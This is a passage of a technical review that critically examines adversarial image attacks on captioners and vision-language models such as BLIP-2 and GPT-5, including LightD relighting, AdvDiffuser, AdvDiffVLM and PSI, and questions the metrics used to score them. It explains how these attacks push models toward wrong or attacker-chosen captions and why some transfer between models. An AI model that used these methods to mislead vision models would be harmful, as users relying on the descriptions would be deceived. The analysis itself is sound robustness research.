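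A captioner can therefore lose a third of its score even if it describes every recoloured picture correctly. Some unknown part of the losses from SemanticAdv, ColorFool and AdvCF comes from such correct descriptions. They can't explain all of the losses, because many human captions mention no colours, and a captioner loses nothing for naming a changed colour when no reference mentions the original one. ALA and EdgeFool don't change colours, so their losses are better evidence of captioning errors.

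CIDEr scores can be just as misleading for real captions. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph of a woman on the phone. One captioner wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there was no bench, and scored 0.87 on CIDEr. Another correctly wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and scored 0.54. The true caption's score is 38% lower than the false one's, the same percentage drop that SemanticAdv caused on BLIP. Over a whole test set, the correlation between a caption's CIDEr and the absence of invented objects was only 0.19 to 0.26, depending on the captioner.

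CIDEr is much better at recognising completely wrong captions than at ranking captions that roughly fit the picture. Vedantam and colleagues asked people which of two captions was more similar to a third, which a person had written for a given picture. When one of the two was a human caption for a different picture, CIDEr agreed with the majority 99.7% of the time. When both were machine captions of the right picture, it agreed 72.2% of the time, even with 48 human captions per picture, compared with about five in the MSCOCO and Flickr collections. EdgeFool's 82% loss on ClipCap therefore almost certainly means that the captions are wrong, while ALA's 8% loss on BLIP could be largely due to differences in wording.

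Caption length can also lower CIDEr. On MSCOCO, EdgeFool lowered BLIP-2's CIDEr by 32%, yet METEOR rose from 0.280 to 0.289. The rise may be a misprint, but longer captions could also explain it. METEOR depends mainly on how much of the human caption's content is covered, while CIDEr-D multiplies the score by $e^{-d^2/72}$ for a difference of $d$ words. With five extra words, this factor alone would lower the score by 29%.

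A more direct measure is the share of captions that mention an object absent from the photograph, which Rohrbach and colleagues count using lists of the objects in MSCOCO pictures. Captioners of that time did this in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions without any attack, so the rise above that rate would measure how often an attack makes a captioner invent objects. Another is a score that also uses the image. Sarto and colleagues report that such scores detect a single wrong word about 10 to 12 percentage points more accurately than CIDEr. These scores would have to compare the new caption with the original photograph, because an attack might distort a score computed from the altered one.

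### Comparisons the study leaves out

Yang and colleagues take the lower caption scores as evidence that their caption objective is a useful way to adapt classifier attacks. The scores show that the altered pictures harm captions, but not how much the objective contributed. A random hue shift of the same size would also harm some captions, and so would a picture altered by the original attack to fool a classifier. Without those two controls, readers cannot tell whether an attack gained a lot from the new loss or would have done as well without it.

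The study also doesn't report how often the attacks fool a classifier on the same photographs with the same settings. ALA's earlier success rate of 97.5% on ResNet-50 can't be compared directly with its 8% CIDEr loss on BLIP, because the success rate counts flipped labels while CIDEr gives credit for partial matches. Equally strong changes to the picture could produce both figures. The success rate also came from different photographs and a different network.

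The main text and appendix include sample pictures but no human ratings. This is the largest gap in the evaluation of attacks that change colour, because the automated score does not measure colour.

The results also lack error bars and repeated runs of the two attacks that search at random. If the CIDEr scores of single captions have a standard deviation of about 1, which is a guess, the mean of 1,000 captions has a standard error of about 0.03. Testing two attacks on the same photographs makes their comparison somewhat more precise than that. Even so, the gaps on MSCOCO between SemanticAdv and AdvCF on BLIP-2 (0.015) and between ColorFool and Jadena on ClipCap (0.008) are too small to rank them. ALA's rank is more certain because it did the least damage in eight of the nine combinations, usually by a wide margin.

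## A relighting attack with more to optimise

Yang and colleagues built LightD on the theory that the six adapted attacks did poorly because they had too little to adjust. LightD changes the light in a photograph. It first adjusts two colours and the balance between them, then every pixel of a picture that represents the light. In their tests, the damage to captions more than doubled once the attack could change those pixels. But SemanticAdv, with only two settings, does nearly as much damage to BLIP-2's captions as LightD does, so the number of settings is unlikely to be the main reason the adapted attacks did poorly.

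### From two colours to a relit photograph

LightD first gives the photograph, a palette of colours and a table of directions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures and text. GPT-4o returns a start colour, an end colour and a direction for the light. Yang and colleagues present this step as a way to keep the result natural, but the light is meant to be harmful from the start, since they prompt GPT-4o for a combination that should "effectively obscure the details in the image" and suggest dark colours such as black.

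A simple function $G$ turns these choices into a reference lighting image, a smooth transition from one colour to the other in the chosen direction:

$$L = G(c_s, c_e, d, w).$$

Here $c_s$ and $c_e$ are the two colours and $d$ is the direction. The weight $w$, between 0 and 2, sets how much of the image the start colour covers.

IC-Light then relights the photograph to match $L$. *Scaling In-the-Wild Training for Diffusion-based Illumination Harmonization and Editing* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2025) introduced it for designers and artists as a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in steps. One version follows a written description of the light, and another matches an object's light to a background picture. Both can change the background, which would also change the correct caption. Yang and colleagues avoid this by giving the second version a plain colour gradient as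 its background. The idea seems to come from IC-Light, because *LightCtrl* (2026) describes a hand-made gradient background as one of IC-Light's applications.

### How much of the photograph survives

According to Yang and colleagues, the relit pictures differ from the originals only in illumination. IC-Light's training encourages this, but tests by other researchers suggest that the model sometimes changes more than the lighting.

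The training relies on the fact that light adds up. If brightness is recorded on a linear scale, a photograph taken with two lamps on is the sum of two photographs taken with one lamp each:

$$I_{L_1+L_2} = I_{L_1} + I_{L_2}.$$

Zhang and colleagues penalised IC-Light when its prediction for the combined light disagreed with a learned combination of its predictions for the two separate lights. A model that invents new details or surface colours each time it relights an object would incur this penalty. On 50,000 renderings of 3D objects, the penalty raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 20.3 to 23.7. At 23.7, pixel values are still typically off by about 17 out of 255, though some of that error comes from getting the light wrong rather than from losing detail.

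Photographs of people and streets are harder to relight. *HumanOLAT* (2025) found that IC-Light generally lit people plausibly but consistently failed to preserve eye colour and mouth shape. *LightCity* (2026) found that IC-Light struggled with complex outdoor scenes. MSCOCO contains many cluttered scenes with small objects, so relighting alone might alter some objects enough to change the correct caption.

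### Optimising the settings, then the lighting image

The first round of optimisation adjusts the two colours and the weight, which makes seven numbers if each colour has a red, a green and a blue component. The direction stays as GPT-4o chose it. With $\theta$ for the seven numbers and $J$ for the caption objective that the adapted attacks also used, each step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\theta J),$$

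where $\alpha$ is the step size. The second round takes the lighting image that these settings produce and adjusts every pixel of it, so it has as many values to adjust as an ordinary pixel attack. In each step, the attack resizes the lighting image to $M$ different sizes, relights the photograph with each copy and adds up the gradients:

$$L \leftarrow L + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_L \sum_{j=1}^{M} J(R_j)\Big),$$

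where $R_j$ is the photograph relit with copy $j$. The resizing comes from an earlier attack, SGA, which used it to make adversarial images transfer better between models.

Yang and colleagues give no limit on how much a pixel of the lighting image may change, so after the second round the image need not resemble light from any lamp. IC-Light receives the background as extra channels alongside the photograph, which probably lets a pattern in one part of the lighting image affect the same part of the output. The second round is therefore closer to a pixel attack passed through an image generator than to a search over lamps. The constraints on it are IC-Light's tendency to produce pictures that look like photographs and the cosine term in the objective.

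Both rounds need gradients through IC-Light. These exist because IC-Light consists of neural networks, although *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) calls it non-differentiable and uses a gradient-free search in its relighting attack, ITA. The difficulty is the memory needed to compute the gradients through many denoising steps. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two solutions in an attack on classifiers. One recomputes intermediate results to save memory and gives the exact gradient, while the other skips the denoising steps and approximates it. Both fooled the surrogate more than 99% of the time, but the exact version fooled other classifiers 88.0% of the time and the approximate one 75.3%. Yang and colleagues don't specify which method they used or how many steps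 the attack takes.

### Testing the search-space explanation

The best test of the search-space explanation is an ablation in which Yang and colleagues switched off parts of LightD and ran the attack against BLIP-2 on 1,000 MSCOCO photographs.

| What the attack optimised | Copies of the lighting image | CIDEr | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (unaltered photographs) | | 1.330 | |
| the settings only | | 1.136 | −15% |
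| the lighting image only | 5 | 0.868 | −35% |
| both | 5 | 0.811 | −39% |
| both, starting from random colours | 5 | 0.829 | −38% |
| both | 1 | 0.954 | −28% |
| both | 3 | 0.836 | −37% |
| both | 7 | 0.817 | −39% |

With the same generator, captioner and objective, optimising the lighting image does more than twice as much damage as optimising the settings, and optimising both does slightly more than optimising the image alone. This is good evidence that a larger search space makes a stronger attack for this generator.

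But the larger space doesn't account for the whole gain. The first round uses no resized copies, so its CIDEr of 1.136 should be compared with the 0.954 that the full attack reached with a single copy. Using five copies instead of one lowered CIDEr by a further 0.143, or 44% of the total gain over the settings alone, without giving the attack anything new to adjust. Averaging may help because IC-Light starts from random noise. If each relighting uses new noise, a single gradient partly reflects the noise in that run. Five copies also require about five times as much computation, and Yang and colleagues report no run that spent the same computation on more steps with one copy.

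The ablation also has no result for photographs that LightD relit without optimisation. Some of the 15% drop must come from relighting alone, especially since GPT-4o was asked for light that hides details.

Liu and colleagues did run this control for ITA, which also uses IC-Light. ITA places three soft spots of light in the picture and adjusts the position, brightness and radius of each, which makes twelve numbers to optimise. An evolutionary search tries 20 candidates in each of up to 200 rounds. GPT-4 graded how well the captions matched the photographs. For one version of BLIP-2, the grade was 75.1 on unaltered photographs, 67.4 under random lights and 60.9 under optimised lights. Random relighting accounted for over half of that drop, and its share ranged from 24% to 64% across six captioners.

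These shares may not apply to LightD, because ITA's lights were chosen to make a CLIP model misclassify the photographs, and a search aimed directly at the caption should improve more on random light. Even so, optimising LightD's seven settings may have achieved much less than the 15% suggests.

It is also doubtful that GPT-4o makes the attack stronger. CIDEr was 0.811 with its colours and 0.829 with random ones, a gap smaller than the rough standard error of 0.03 estimated earlier for 1,000 captions. Yang and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's main benefit is more natural pictures. They support this with examples and a slightly better NIQE (8.35 against 8.48), but no human ratings.

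### LightD against the adapted attacks

The table compares LightD with the adapted attack that lowered CIDEr most in each case.

| Captioner and photographs | LightD: CIDEr | Strongest adapted attack: CIDEr | LightD: NIQE | Clean: NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClipCap, MSCOCO | 0.211 (−81%) | EdgeFool, 0.200 (−82%) | 8.65 | 9.53 |
| ClipCap, Flickr8K | 0.088 (−84%) | EdgeFool, 0.143 (−74%) | 8.24 | 9.35 |
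| ClipCap, Flickr30K | 0.086 (−80%) | EdgeFool, 0.096 (−78%) | 8.41 | 9.88 |
| BLIP, MSCOCO | 0.502 (−63%) | EdgeFool, 0.619 (−54%) | 9.78 | 5.79 |
| BLIP, Flickr8K | 0.193 (−77%) | EdgeFool, 0.313 (−63%) | 5.93 | 5.64 |
| BLIP, Flickr30K | 0.190 (−72%) | EdgeFool, 0.237 (−65%) | 9.82 | 5.62 |
| BLIP-2, MSCOCO | 0.811 (−39%) | SemanticAdv, 0.835 (−37%) | 8.35 | 9.52 |
| BLIP-2, Flickr8K | 0.503 (−46%) | AdvCF, 0.542 (−41%) | 8.30 | 9.63 |
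| BLIP-2, Flickr30K | 0.417 (−44%) | SemanticAdv, 0.434 (−42%) | 8.58 | 10.09 |

LightD has the lowest CIDEr in eight of the nine cases and is nearly level with EdgeFool in the ninth, ClipCap on MSCOCO. Its lead is clearest on BLIP, at 7 to 14 percentage points. On BLIP-2 it leads by only 2 to 4 points, and its lead there on MSCOCO, 0.024 in CIDEr, is again within the rough standard error.

LightD's small lead over SemanticAdv is a problem for the search-space explanation, because SemanticAdv is a random search over just two settings. With one copy instead of five, LightD scores 0.954, which would put it behind SemanticAdv, AdvCF, EdgeFool and Jadena. Yang and colleagues don't mention giving the adapted attacks a similar averaging step, which could have strengthened the four that use gradients.

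LightD isn't always the strongest attack on question answering, either. On DAQUAR, a set of questions about indoor scenes, SemanticAdv lowered BLIP-2's accuracy to 6.9% and LightD only to 8.5%, although Yang and colleagues describe LightD as the best on both models and both datasets.

On ClipCap and BLIP-2, LightD's pictures have the best (lowest) NIQE of all the captioning attacks, 9% to 15% below the scores of the untouched photographs. An altered picture can't be more natural than a real photograph, so the lower scores must reflect something other than naturalness. IC-Light redraws the whole picture, and its output may have smoother fine detail than a compressed photograph.

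On BLIP, LightD's image quality scores look bad. Its NIQE on MSCOCO is 9.78, compared with 5.79 for clean photographs and 8.31 for EdgeFool, and on Flickr30K it has the worst score of all the attacks. If the scores are taken at face value, LightD has the same combination of strong damage and poor quality that Yang and colleagues criticise in other attacks.

These scores may be misleading, however. On Flickr8K, LightD's pictures for BLIP score 5.93, and those for questions about MSCOCO photographs score 5.72, slightly better than clean. It would be odd for one attack on one model to produce good pictures in two runs and terrible ones in the other two. The cause may again be picture size: a score of 9.8 is close to that of clean photographs in the ClipCap and BLIP-2 runs, so Yang and colleagues may have scored two of the BLIP runs at the smaller size. Rescoring all the pictures at one size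 would show whether they did.

### The generator as a rival explanation

LightD differs from the adapted attacks in both its search space and its generator, IC-Light. IC-Light can add shadows and highlights that a colour curve can't, and it also redraws details. Perhaps those abilities explain LightD's lead.

IC-Light probably helps an attacker by letting them adjust many values while the picture still looks like a photograph. It isn't needed to ruin captions, because Mei and colleagues did that with small pixel changes alone. If anything, it probably reduces the damage by smoothing away some of the patterns the attacker puts into the lighting image.

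IC-Light also isn't especially harmful when the attacker has little to adjust. Optimising only its settings lowered BLIP-2's CIDEr by 15%, while SemanticAdv's hue and saturation shifts lowered it by 37%.

A later attack did more harm than ITA with fewer settings and no generator. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, project a coloured triangle onto the scene. They cite LightD but compare their attack, MSLA, with ITA on the same 300 photographs. Nine numbers set the triangle's position, size, shape and colour, and its opacity stays at 50%. Like ITA, MSLA optimises the light to make a CLIP model misclassify the photograph. For the same version of BLIP-2, the caption grade fell to 53.9 under MSLA and to 60.9 under ITA. MSLA was also stronger on the other five captioners.

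The triangle must fit in a circle whose radius is at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so it can cover at most about 5% of a square picture. It may work by looking like an object. In one example, the captioner described a tyre as a pink umbrella, and in another a swan as a kite. The comparison with ITA isn't entirely even, because MSLA can try up to 10,000 candidates per photograph and ITA up to 4,000, and ITA also penalises visible differences from the original. Zhao and colleagues give no naturalness scores for their pictures, and human raters would probably give low scores to a picture with a pink triangle on it.

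As with the adapted attacks, what the settings control may matter more than how many there are, and here it perhaps also matters more than the generator. Extra settings can even hinder a search. Liu and colleagues found that ITA fooled a CLIP model most often with two lights, although a third would have added four more numbers to adjust.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could vary the generator and the search space independently. One set of runs would relight photographs with IC-Light, and the other would multiply each pixel by the matching pixel of the lighting image. In both sets, the attacker would adjust the lighting image as a grid of coloured cells, first 4 by 4, then 16 by 16, then 64 by 64, and finally pixel by pixel. Every run would use the same photographs, captioner, objective, starting light and number of gradient computations. Both sets would also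 need a run without optimisation, to measure the effect of the starting light alone.

If the size of the search space matters, CIDEr should fall as the grid gets finer, with or without IC-Light. If the generator matters more, IC-Light should lower CIDEr more than multiplication does, even on the coarsest grid. But finer grids allow less natural pictures. Each attack should therefore be run with several weights on its naturalness term, and the attacks should be compared on pictures that human raters find equally natural.

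Jiang and colleagues have done part of such an experiment on classifiers. They used one diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and adjusted either the noisy code from which it produces the picture or the numerical form of its text prompt. At the model's standard picture size, the code has 16,384 numbers and the prompt has 59,136. Both versions fooled the surrogate at least 99.5% of the time, but adjusting the code fooled other classifiers 88.0% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the prompt. The smaller search space therefore gave the stronger attack, but it also changed the pictures more, scoring 0.23 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference, against 0.09 for the prompt. Some of its advantage may come from these larger changes.

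## A diffusion attack whose images score well but rarely change the caption

Jiang and colleagues tested their diffusion attacks only on classifiers. A year earlier, in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*, Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024) had adapted AdvDiffuser, an older diffusion attack on classifiers, to captioners by giving it a new loss. Its images had the best BRISQUE scores of the attacks they compared, so they should have looked the most natural. The attack put the intended object into the caption for up to 88.9% of photographs when the attacker had the captioner's own image encoder, but for only about 10% when the captioner was BLIP-2. Guo and colleagues blame AdvDiffuser's mask and its denoising, but their results suggest that most of the drop in success came from moving the images to a different model.

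### Gradient steps inside a denoiser

In 2023, Chen, Gao and colleagues introduced *AdvDiffuser*, which alters the image during a diffusion model's denoising. Each step $t$ gives a slightly clearer picture $z_0$. The attack then takes up to 25 gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss, while staying within a distance $\epsilon_t$ of $z_0$. This limit is a fixed fraction of the noise at that step, so it shrinks as the picture gets clearer. The next denoising step removes some of the attack's changes, mainly those that resemble noise. Changes that could belong to a photograph are more likely to stay.

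A mask ties the result to a particular photograph $x$. GradCAM, a method that uses a classifier's gradients to map which regions led to its label, gives every pixel a value $m$ between 0 and 1, with the highest values on the main object. After the gradient steps have turned $z_0$ into $z_I$, the attack blends

$$x_{t-1} = m \odot x^{obj}_{t-1} + (1-m) \odot z_I,$$

where $x^{obj}_{t-1}$ is the original photograph with the amount of noise that suits step $t-1$. In the last round this amount is zero. A pixel with $m = 1$ therefore ends up exactly as it was in the photograph, and a pixel with $m = 0.8$ keeps only a fifth of its difference from it. The attack has to do most of its work in the background.

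When Chen, Gao and colleagues had full access to the classifier, the method reduced accuracy to at most 0.6% on all four ImageNet classifiers they attacked, three of which had been hardened against attacks. The altered images stayed very close to the originals.

To aim AdvDiffuser at captioners, Guo and colleagues replaced the classification loss with the kind of feature matching that Zhao, Pang and colleagues had used,

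$$J = \cos\big(\phi(x'),\, \phi(x_{tar})\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a CLIP image encoder and $x_{tar}$ is a picture that Stable Diffusion generated from an MSCOCO caption.

The adaptation changed more than the loss. The original attack was white-box, needed only a wrong label, and ended each round of gradient steps as soon as it got one. The adapted attack had to get chosen content from captioners that the attacker mostly couldn't inspect, and it had no wrong label to use as a stopping point. Guo and colleagues also ran it with 200 denoising steps, half as many as Chen, Gao and colleagues had used on ImageNet.

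### One captioner fooled and four mostly not

The attacker had four CLIP encoders as surrogates. UniDiffuser, one of the five victims, uses one of these encoders (ViT-B/32), so the attack on it was grey-box. The attacks on BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and Img2LLM were black-box. An attack counted as successful if the victim's description of the picture included the main object of the target caption. No unaltered photograph met this criterion, so accidental matches weren't a problem here, though they may have inflated the results of the 2018 experiment.

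| Success rate | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | Img2LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ens | 99.1% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| CWA | 100% | 5.2% | 3.8% | 7.1% | 5.4% |
| SIA-Ens | 100% | 49.6% | 40.4% | 84.7% | 27.0% |
| SIA-CWA | 100% | 51.8% | 47.8% | 89.5% | 40.6% |
| AdvDiffuser, equal weights | 86.7% | 8.6% | 8.2% | 25.3% | 11.5% |
| AdvDiffuser, adaptive weights | 88.9% | 10.4% | 9.6% | 27.4% | 14.8% |
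| AdvDiffVLM | 100% | 66.7% | 58.6% | 91.2% | 43.8% |

The first four attacks are norm-bounded, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, and Guo and colleagues gave them the same cosine loss. Ens is the simplest and follows the combined gradient of the four encoders. CWA searches for an image where every surrogate's loss is flat nearby, so that a slightly different encoder should still respond in the same way. SIA divides the image into a grid of blocks, applies a random transformation such as a flip or rotation to each block, and averages the gradient over 20 such copies. The averaging removes changes that only work for one exact arrangement of pixels. SIA-CWA combines the two methods.

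AdvDiffVLM is Guo and colleagues' own attack. Like AdvDiffuser, it inserts gradients into the denoising, but it adds them to the diffusion model's estimate of the noise rather than to the picture. It starts from a moderately noisy version of the photograph, whereas AdvDiffuser starts from pure noise. Its mask resets small patches to the original at random, with probabilities based on GradCAM, so no part of the picture is permanently protected from change. The attack repeats the whole procedure ten times, each time starting from its previous output.

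SIA-CWA beat AdvDiffuser by a wide margin on all five captioners, but norm-bounded attacks don't beat it in general. Ens and CWA, without SIA's transformed copies, did worse than AdvDiffuser on every black-box captioner. Adding SIA to Ens raised its success on BLIP-2 from 0.9% to 49.6% with the same encoders, pixel limit and number of iterations. The copies require 20 times as many gradient computations, about 6,000 per picture in all. AdvDiffuser's settings allow up to 5,000, so a lack of computation is very unlikely to explain its failure.

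AdvDiffVLM leads SIA-CWA by 15 percentage points on BLIP-2. (Guo and colleagues give the lead as 10.9 points in their text, which doesn't match their table.) The lead is much smaller on the commercial systems of the time. Against GPT-4V, AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 37 of 100 photographs and SIA-CWA on 35. But AdvDiffVLM was much faster, taking 139 seconds per picture, compared with 732 for SIA-CWA and about 600 for AdvDiffuser.

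### Why BRISQUE disagrees with the other scores

Guo and colleagues scored the pictures from nine attacks in four ways. Lower is better for every score except SSIM.

| | BRISQUE | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA-Ens | 55.61 | 0.693 | 0.299 | 117.3 |
| SIA-CWA | 56.02 | 0.689 | 0.331 | 125.3 |
| AdvDiffuser, equal weights | 14.61 | 0.652 | 0.307 | 115.5 |
| AdvDiffuser, adaptive weights | 15.32 | 0.647 | 0.310 | 126.7 |
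| AdvDiffVLM | 32.96 | 0.699 | 0.293 | 107.4 |
| AdvDiffVLM, one pass | 16.80 | 0.719 | 0.236 | 96.1 |

The two versions of AdvDiffuser have the best BRISQUE of the nine attacks and the worst SSIM. Their LPIPS is in the middle, and the version with adaptive weights has the worst FID.

The scores disagree because they answer different questions. BRISQUE depends only on the altered picture. SSIM, which *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes as a measure of fidelity to the original, compares the two pictures in one small window at a time:

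$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average brightness of the window in the two pictures, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the standard deviations, $\sigma_{xx'}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants.

Suppose a window shows grass with a standard deviation of 20 on the 0 to 255 scale. One attack adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the grass. With the usual constant $c_2 = 58.5$, the window's SSIM is 0.90. Another attack replaces the grass with different grass of the same brightness and contrast. The blades no longer line up with the original, so the covariance is about zero and the SSIM is 0.07. BRISQUE would rank the second attack higher, because the new grass, unlike the noisy grass, has the statistics of a photograph.

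AdvDiffuser resembles the second attack. Its diffusion model paints a new background, which has little noise but doesn't match the old one. Guo and colleagues observe that AdvDiffuser "significantly alters the non-salient area" and consider the visual effect poor. The norm-bounded attacks are closer to the first, but they don't get a high SSIM either, because noise lowers the SSIM more where the photograph is smooth. In a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 2, the same noise lowers it to 0.40.

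LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes from the two pictures, so it penalizes a shifted blade of grass less than SSIM does. FID compares the mean and covariance of such features over two sets of pictures, so it can't score a single picture. Both scores have a weakness here, since an attack designed to change one network's features may also change the features these scores use.

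Guo and colleagues call AdvDiffuser's BRISQUE "marginally better" than that of their own attack, AdvDiffVLM, although it is less than half as high. Most of that gap comes from AdvDiffVLM's ten repetitions. After a single pass, its BRISQUE was 16.80, close to AdvDiffuser's. More repetitions made the attack transfer better, with diminishing returns, but lowered image quality.

The adapted AdvDiffuser also changes images far more than the original did. When the original attacked classifiers, its SSIM was 0.97 to 0.99 and its LPIPS 0.03 to 0.05. With the new loss, SSIM fell to about 0.65 and LPIPS rose to 0.31. The two studies used different photographs and settings, but a gap this large probably reflects the harder goal and the missing stopping rule. The adapted attack's images score well only on BRISQUE.

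### The mask and the denoiser

According to Guo and colleagues, AdvDiffuser does badly on captioners because its mask leaves too little of the picture to change, and because the denoising removes most of the high-frequency noise (changes that vary from one pixel to the next) that the attack adds.

The second explanation has good theory behind it. DiffPure, a defence against adversarial pictures, adds noise to a picture $x + \delta$ and lets a diffusion model clean it up. After the noise, the picture is

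$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x + \delta) + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; n,$$

where $n$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. The attacker's change $\delta$ shrinks while the noise grows, and the model fills in what it can no longer make out with whatever is typical of photographs. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) recounts a proof that the noise steadily brings the distribution of adversarial pictures closer to that of natural ones.

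A diffusion attack runs its own changes through part of this purification process. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), which introduced the classifier attack DiffAttack, presents this as an advantage because it keeps the images natural and should help the changes survive other purifiers. But when Guo and colleagues ran AdvDiffuser's images through DiffPure, the attack's success rate on UniDiffuser fell from 88.9% to 4.5%. AdvDiffVLM's fell from 100% to 22.4%.

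AdvDiffuser's changes are therefore fragile, as Guo and colleagues believe. But the fall also shows that the denoising inside the attack left many fragile changes in place, since DiffPure would otherwise have had little to remove. The order of the steps may explain why. AdvDiffuser takes its gradient steps after each denoising step, so the changes from the last round are never denoised, and those from the rounds just before it are denoised only a few times.

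The changes may not even be high-frequency. Chen, Gao and colleagues call them "shape-specific" and contrast them with the high-frequency noise of a rival attack. Both teams judged this from amplified pictures of the changes and reported no frequency spectrum.

UniDiffuser's results are stronger evidence against both explanations. The images shown to UniDiffuser went through the same mask and denoising as those shown to BLIP-2, yet 86.7 to 88.9% of its captions included the target object. UniDiffuser was also writing captions, so AdvDiffuser still worked after the change of task, but it failed when the attacker no longer had the victim's encoder.

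A smaller experiment with ViT-B/32 as the only surrogate supports this reading. Guo and colleagues measured how similar the victim's text was to the target caption, on a scale where unrelated captions already score about 0.5:

| Similarity to the target caption | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered photographs | 0.477 | 0.493 | 0.519 |
| AdvDiffuser, one surrogate | 0.693 | 0.501 | 0.524 |
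| AdvDiffuser, four surrogates | 0.693 | 0.542 | 0.560 |

Removing three surrogates made no difference on UniDiffuser, but it cut the gain on BLIP-2 and LLaVA by more than 80%. The mask and the denoising can't explain that, because the change was in the surrogates.

Ens is further evidence that removing AdvDiffuser's mask and denoising would not by itself have made it transfer. Ens has no denoiser and no mask limiting which pixels it can change, and it fooled UniDiffuser 99.1% of the time but BLIP-2 less than 1% of the time. The attacks that did transfer had other features that AdvDiffuser lacks, such as SIA's transformed copies or AdvDiffVLM's repeated passes, each of which forces the changes to survive a new round of noise.

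The mask and the denoiser may still weaken the attack somewhat. AdvDiffuser achieved about 79% of AdvDiffVLM's gain in similarity on UniDiffuser, but only a third on BLIP-2. A slightly weakened change to the image may still work on a known encoder but fail on an unknown one. If so, the design weakens the attack more when it is transferred to another model, and the success rates on UniDiffuser understate this effect.

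No ablation in Guo and colleagues' study separates these possibilities. Removing the mask from AdvDiffVLM made the attack transfer slightly better and its images slightly worse, but that mask is much looser than AdvDiffuser's. They report no run of AdvDiffuser without its mask, or with the same gradient steps and no denoising. Running these two versions against UniDiffuser and BLIP-2, with and without SIA's copies, would show how much each part contributes.

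### Diffusion attacks since then

Few researchers have tried diffusion attacks on captioners. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues ten papers on diffusion and vision-language models and finds only two attacks, including AdvDiffVLM, that steer the denoising or compute gradients through it. Most of the others use a diffusion model only to generate images for another attack.

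*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) measured how well diffusion attacks transfer between image classifiers. DiffAttack fooled its surrogate, ResNet-50, on 92.7% of photographs, but it fooled eight other classifiers on only 29.4% to 51.5%, even though any wrong label counted as a success. A diffusion attack can therefore lose half its success or more even when the task stays the same.

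DiffAttack's pictures looked the best. Eight people judged single pictures as original or modified, and they took 57.0% of DiffAttack's pictures for originals, compared with 91.5% of the clean photographs and only 19.0% of the pictures from LTA, Shaar and colleagues' own attack. LTA's average success rate, which includes the surrogate, was 89.9%. LTA adjusts the compressed code from which Stable Diffusion's decoder produces a picture, without any denoising steps. Smoothing the changes to that code at regular intervals improved the LPIPS from 0.369 to 0.204 but cut the average success rate from 96.8% to 82.0%. Smoothing removes fine detail, as denoising does, so this result gives some support to Guo and colleagues' second explanation, although LTA still transferred far better than DiffAttack after smoothing.

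The best evidence on captioning comes from Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*. Their attack, PSI, also adds gradient steps throughout the denoising. But where AdvDiffuser and AdvDiffVLM always compare the whole picture with the whole target, PSI compares a different region at each step, starting with the target's main object and widening to the full target picture. Yao and colleagues switched off parts of PSI and asked GPT-5 to describe the results:

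| | Success on GPT-5 | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 78.6% | 22.14 |
| without diffusion, pixel limit 16 | 75.5% | 51.49 |
| without diffusion, pixel limit 12 | 65.5% | 42.45 |
| without the changing regions | 22.8% | 22.28 |

Denoising improved the pictures' BRISQUE without reducing the success rate. The changing regions more than tripled the success rate and left BRISQUE almost the same. In this attack, at least, the changes fail to transfer because of a single fixed comparison, which AdvDiffuser also uses, and not because of denoising. PSI ends with a lower similarity to the target on the surrogates than AdvDiffVLM does, so a very high similarity there may mean that the attack has fitted quirks of the surrogates.

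Another test shows that denoising can weaken an attack that makes all its changes at the start. When PSI did this, its success rate on GPT-5 fell from 78.6% to 57.2%, and the visible differences were slightly larger. AdvDiffuser spreads its changes over all the steps, as PSI normally does, so it should avoid most of this loss.

In the same study, AdvDiffVLM succeeded on only 13.1% of photographs against GPT-5 and 29.1% against MiniGPT-4. The MiniGPT-4 rate is half what Guo and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different surrogates, targets and success criteria. Two norm-bounded attacks that compare random crops, M-Attack and FOA, reached 73.8% and 75.8% on GPT-5. Their LPIPS was about the same as AdvDiffVLM's, but their BRISQUE was more than twice as high, near 50. As in Guo and colleagues' table, BRISQUE separates the diffusion attacks from the noisy ones much more sharply than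 LPIPS does.

BRISQUE can also change little when an image drifts from the original. PSI normally carries information from the source photograph through the denoising to keep the result close to that photograph. Without that step, LPIPS rose from 0.192 to 0.241, while BRISQUE rose only from 22.1 to 23.6.

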